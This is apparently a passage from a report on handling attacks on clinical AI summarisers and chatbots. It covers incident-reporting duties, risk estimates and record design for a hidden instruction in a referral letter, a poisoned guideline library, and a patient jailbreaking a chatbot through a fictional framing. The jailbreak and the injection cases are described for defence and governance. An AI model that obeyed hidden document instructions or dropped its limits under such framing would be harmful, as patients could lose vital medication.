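| Network and information systems rules | Below the threshold with one patient at risk | No, but the hospital can ask the NHS data security helpline for support | Hospital to health department, if over the threshold | 72 hours |
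| Data protection law | Possibly a personal data breach | Only if people's rights are at risk | Hospital to the Information Commissioner | 72 hours |

The entry for data protection is uncertain because the law counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, and the hidden line changed the summary but not the chart. A cautious hospital would ask its data protection officer on the first day, since the 72-hour period might already have started.

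Neither country requires the hospital to tell an outside body that someone attacked its summariser.

### If the patient is harmed

Now suppose the pharmacist is off sick, nobody notices the gap, and the patient has a stroke five days later. A US hospital must report the injury to the manufacturer within 10 working days and include it in an annual summary due on 1 January. Doctors' offices have neither duty, because the FDA excludes them from the facilities that must report.

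The deadline runs from when the hospital becomes aware of the event, and the hospital may take a long time to connect the stroke with the summary. Atrial fibrillation can cause a stroke even in patients who take every dose, so her doctors may see nothing to investigate.

The known injury also means the manufacturer would have to report the problem to the FDA even if it warned its customers and distributed a fix on time.

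In Great Britain, a manufacturer couldn't avoid reporting on the grounds that its software had no direct contact with the patient, because MHRA's *Reporting adverse incidents involving Software as a Medical Device* covers events that may cause indirect harm. AI Standards Hub's summary of that document, *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, gives absence of treatment as an example, which fits the missing apixaban.

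The English hospital would raise its harm grade to severe or fatal and estimate how much the incident contributed to the outcome. It would also have a legal duty to tell the patient or her family what happened. One casualty is enough to pass the threshold in the health department's guide, but only if it occurs immediately and as a direct result of the incident. It is unclear whether a stroke after five days qualifies. If a later clinical review concludes that it does, the hospital has 72 hours to report the incident after learning of that conclusion.

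### If the tool is exempt from device law

A US summariser is probably exempt, so this version may be the most realistic. Three of the five rows in the US table no longer apply, including all of the manufacturer's duties. The hospital can still report the incident to its PSO, ECRI and the vendor.

An English hospital loses less, since a commercial summariser would probably remain under the MHRA's rules. However, the MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* says the new rules don't apply to devices that healthcare establishments make in house, which have separate guidance. The safety standards and LFPSE cover the tool whether the hospital bought it or built it.

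### If the source is a shared library

Next, suppose the attacker plants a false guideline in a library that 30 hospital trusts search. The guideline advises stopping anticoagulants in every patient with a chest infection, and this advice appears in the summaries of five patients at each trust.

The manufacturer probably now faces its shortest deadlines, five working days in the United States and two days in Great Britain. The repair is easier than with a letter because whoever runs the library can delete the passage everywhere at once, after saving a copy and a list of the searches that retrieved it.

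The hospitals' own duties are less clear. If each English trust counts only its own five patients, none exceeds the threshold of 50, although 150 patients are at risk. Counting everyone affected by the incident would be more sensible. The guide would then require all 30 trusts to report separately.

A bill now before Parliament could also place duties on the vendor. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that regulated organisations would have to send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, even if the incident hadn't disrupted services immediately. This would suit a poisoned library much better than the current rules do. Managed service providers would also have to warn affected customers. The Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

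The summariser's vendor might count as a managed service provider under the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The library's publisher might not, but the bill also covers designated critical suppliers (Shelby, 2026).

### If a patient jailbreaks a chatbot

In the last version, the patient manipulates the model herself. She bruises easily and wants to stop taking apixaban, but the hospital's chatbot keeps telling her to ask her doctor first. She describes her situation as the plot of a novel, and the chatbot writes a plan for stopping the drug, which she follows.

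For the manufacturer, this is foreseeable misuse that belongs in the risk analysis. The event is also a patient safety matter because she was using a service the hospital provided. If she had used a general-purpose chatbot, the event would be harder to classify because no care provider would have been involved, but the doctors treating her should still record what she tells them.

Much of the earlier procedure is unnecessary here. The hospital has no malicious document to quarantine and no outsider to find, and it can limit its search for other patients to conversations with similar wording. The evidence is her private conversation, so the hospital should ask for her consent, where possible, before sharing it.

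Staff should avoid calling her an attacker. She wanted to get rid of a side effect, and a patient who expects blame may not mention the chatbot. The most useful response may be to change the chatbot so that repeated questions about stopping a drug lead to a call from a pharmacist.

### Estimating how many patients would be harmed

A hospital deciding how much to spend on prevention might try to estimate the number of injuries from doctored letters:

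expected harms per year = N × m × s × r × i

N is the number of outside documents the summariser processes each year, and m is the share that are malicious. The attack succeeds with probability s, review misses the result with probability r, and the patient is then injured with probability i.

If we assume 100,000 documents a year, a 10% attack success rate, a 50% chance that review misses the problem and a 5% chance of injury, the expected number of harms is 250 × m a year. The 10% lies between the benchmark rates of 1.6% and 37.5% for seriously harmful answers to indirect attacks, and the 50% is close to the result of the adversarial experiment with physicians. The number of documents and the chance of injury are guesses.

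| Malicious share (m) | Malicious documents | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | One every 100 years | One every 40,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 10 years | One every 4,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 a year | One every 400 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 a year | One every 40 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 a year | One every 4 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, so a safety officer could defend a rating of "very low" from the top row or "high" from the bottom row for the same product.

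Checking letters would narrow the range only slowly. If a hospital examined 10,000 random letters and found no attacks, it could be 95% confident that the malicious share was below about 3 in 10,000. A share just under that limit could still cause an injury every 13 years. Ruling out a share above one in a million would take about 3 million letters, or 30 years of this hospital's documents. The share could also jump within a week if someone published an attack line that worked.

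The other terms can change too, because an attacker chooses the target. Someone who sent doctored letters only about patients with mechanical heart valves, who are in particular danger without an anticoagulant, would raise the chance of injury well above 5%.

If manufacturers have no data on probability, the FDA accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or a probability of one. Setting m to one gives an absurd forecast of 250 injuries a year, but the hospital can still use the injury rate per malicious letter, which is one in 400 under these assumptions.

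### Scoring exploitability instead

Version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the tool that the FDA suggests, gives each feature of an attack a fixed weight. For the referral letter, the attacker can work remotely (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), the attacker needs no account (0.85), and a user has to request the summary (0.62):

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8

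The highest possible value is 3.9. The attack can seriously corrupt information but doesn't leak any or shut anything down, which adds about 3.6 for impact. The system rounds the total up to 6.5 out of 10, or "medium".

That score is the same in every row of the table above, but it varies by product. If the software summarised every letter on arrival, without a request, the score would rise to 7.5, or "high". If the attack worked only under unusual conditions, the score would fall to 5.3.

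The score leaves out patient harm, which the FDA wants rated separately, so omitting a vitamin would get the same 6.5 as omitting apixaban. A hospital that looked only at the "medium" rating could leave a potentially fatal flaw unfixed until the next routine update.

The harm formula remains useful for comparing safeguards because the unknown share cancels out. If tests showed that displaying the medication list beside each summary cut the share of problems missed from 50% to 10%, expected harms would fall by 80%, whether attackers sent one letter a year or a hundred.

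Changes to the model need the same kind of test. In the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, Lee and colleagues told models to give their operator's instructions priority over retrieved documents. Seriously harmful answers to indirect attacks fell from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B but rose from 37.5% to 39.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. With 64 attacks per model, that is four fewer harmful answers for Qwen and one more for Llama, so a hospital would want a larger test before relying on either result.

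### One record with a severity and a cause

The hospital can keep one record that describes the case as both a safety event and a security incident. Existing recommendations include parts of this approach. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend reporting through both safety and device channels. Goh and colleagues want hospital IT security and clinical governance teams to review safety events and audit logs periodically, and they divide responsibility for the safeguards among developers, those two teams and clinicians.

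The record below goes further than either proposal and is untested. It has separate entries for the patient's outcome and the suspected cause, so that either can be filled in before the other.

| Entry | Referral case, first day | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None | Safety team |
| Worst credible harm | Fatal stroke | Safety team |
| Cause | Hidden instruction in an outside document | IT security |
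| Certainty about the cause | Confirmed | IT security |
| Exploitability | 6.5 | IT security, with the manufacturer |
| Patients exposed | One known; search under way | Both teams |
| Evidence | Reference to a restricted folder | IT security |
| Reports sent | Manufacturer, by phone | Safety team |

The more urgent of the two assessments would determine how quickly the incident was handled. It would get immediate attention if an attack was confirmed, even if nobody was hurt, or if a patient was injured, even if the cause was unknown. If the model had hallucinated the omission, the first two entries would be the same and the cause would be recorded as "no manipulation found".

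### Duplicated work

A single record wouldn't merge the legal reports. If a patient is injured, an English hospital might still have to submit different forms to LFPSE, the MHRA and the health department. According to NHS England, an older system, StEIS, also remains in use until the next version of LFPSE replaces it.

Staff could at least collect the facts once. Data security reporting offers a precedent for going further. Under the Data Security and Protection Toolkit's *Incident reporting*, one online tool sends incident reports to the Information Commissioner, the health department and NHS England.

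A bigger problem is that IT security would have to look at every suspected AI error, most of which would probably be hallucinations. If a hospital had 20 a month, a two-day investigation of each would take 40 working days, which no hospital would accept. Comparing the visible and extracted text would take 15 minutes per error, or five hours in total, and the team could limit full investigations to mismatches and clusters of similar errors. The comparison would miss a poisoned model, but a cluster might reveal one.

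### Conflicting confidentiality rules

The two teams need different information. NHS England asks LFPSE users to avoid submitting anything that identifies a patient, but an investigator needs the original letter, which identifies the patient throughout. The shared record should therefore give the location of the evidence but not include the evidence itself, and only a few named people should be able to open the folder where it is stored.

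US hospitals have a similar problem with legal privilege. They can keep the facts, such as the letter, prompt and times, in an ordinary record that they share with the manufacturer, and put their analysis of what staff did wrong in the privileged file for the PSO.

LFPSE's ownership rule could also cause trouble. If a hospital records that an incident happened under another provider's care, the record becomes visible to that provider and belongs to it, and the hospital may no longer be able to see it. This makes sense for a pressure ulcer that began in a nursing home, but in the referral case it could give the record to the person who hid the line. The false summary was the hospital's own incident, so the hospital should record it that way and let IT security decide how to approach the clinic.

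### No shared code for the cause

The two labels help other hospitals only if everyone describes the cause in the same way, and there is no common code for manipulation. The category "computer system security problem" in the NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* comes close. Its example is a cyberattack that corrupts patient data stored on a device and leads to a wrong or delayed diagnosis. The hidden line corrupted no stored data, so one hospital might choose this category and another might call the same event a software error.

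LFPSE received 829,300 events in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*. The 150 reports in the shared-library case would be about one in 5,500 of these. To find them, an analyst would have to guess which words the reporters had used.

A short list of causes would probably be enough: an instruction hidden in a document, false material in a library, a user bypassing the model's limits, a corrupted model, and unknown. Until the national forms include such a list, hospitals could agree on a standard phrase for each cause and type it into the free text, which LFPSE does upload.

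Safety and security staff might still apply the codes differently. Before adopting the codes, NHS England or AHRQ could give both groups the same 20 written cases and measure how often the groups agree.
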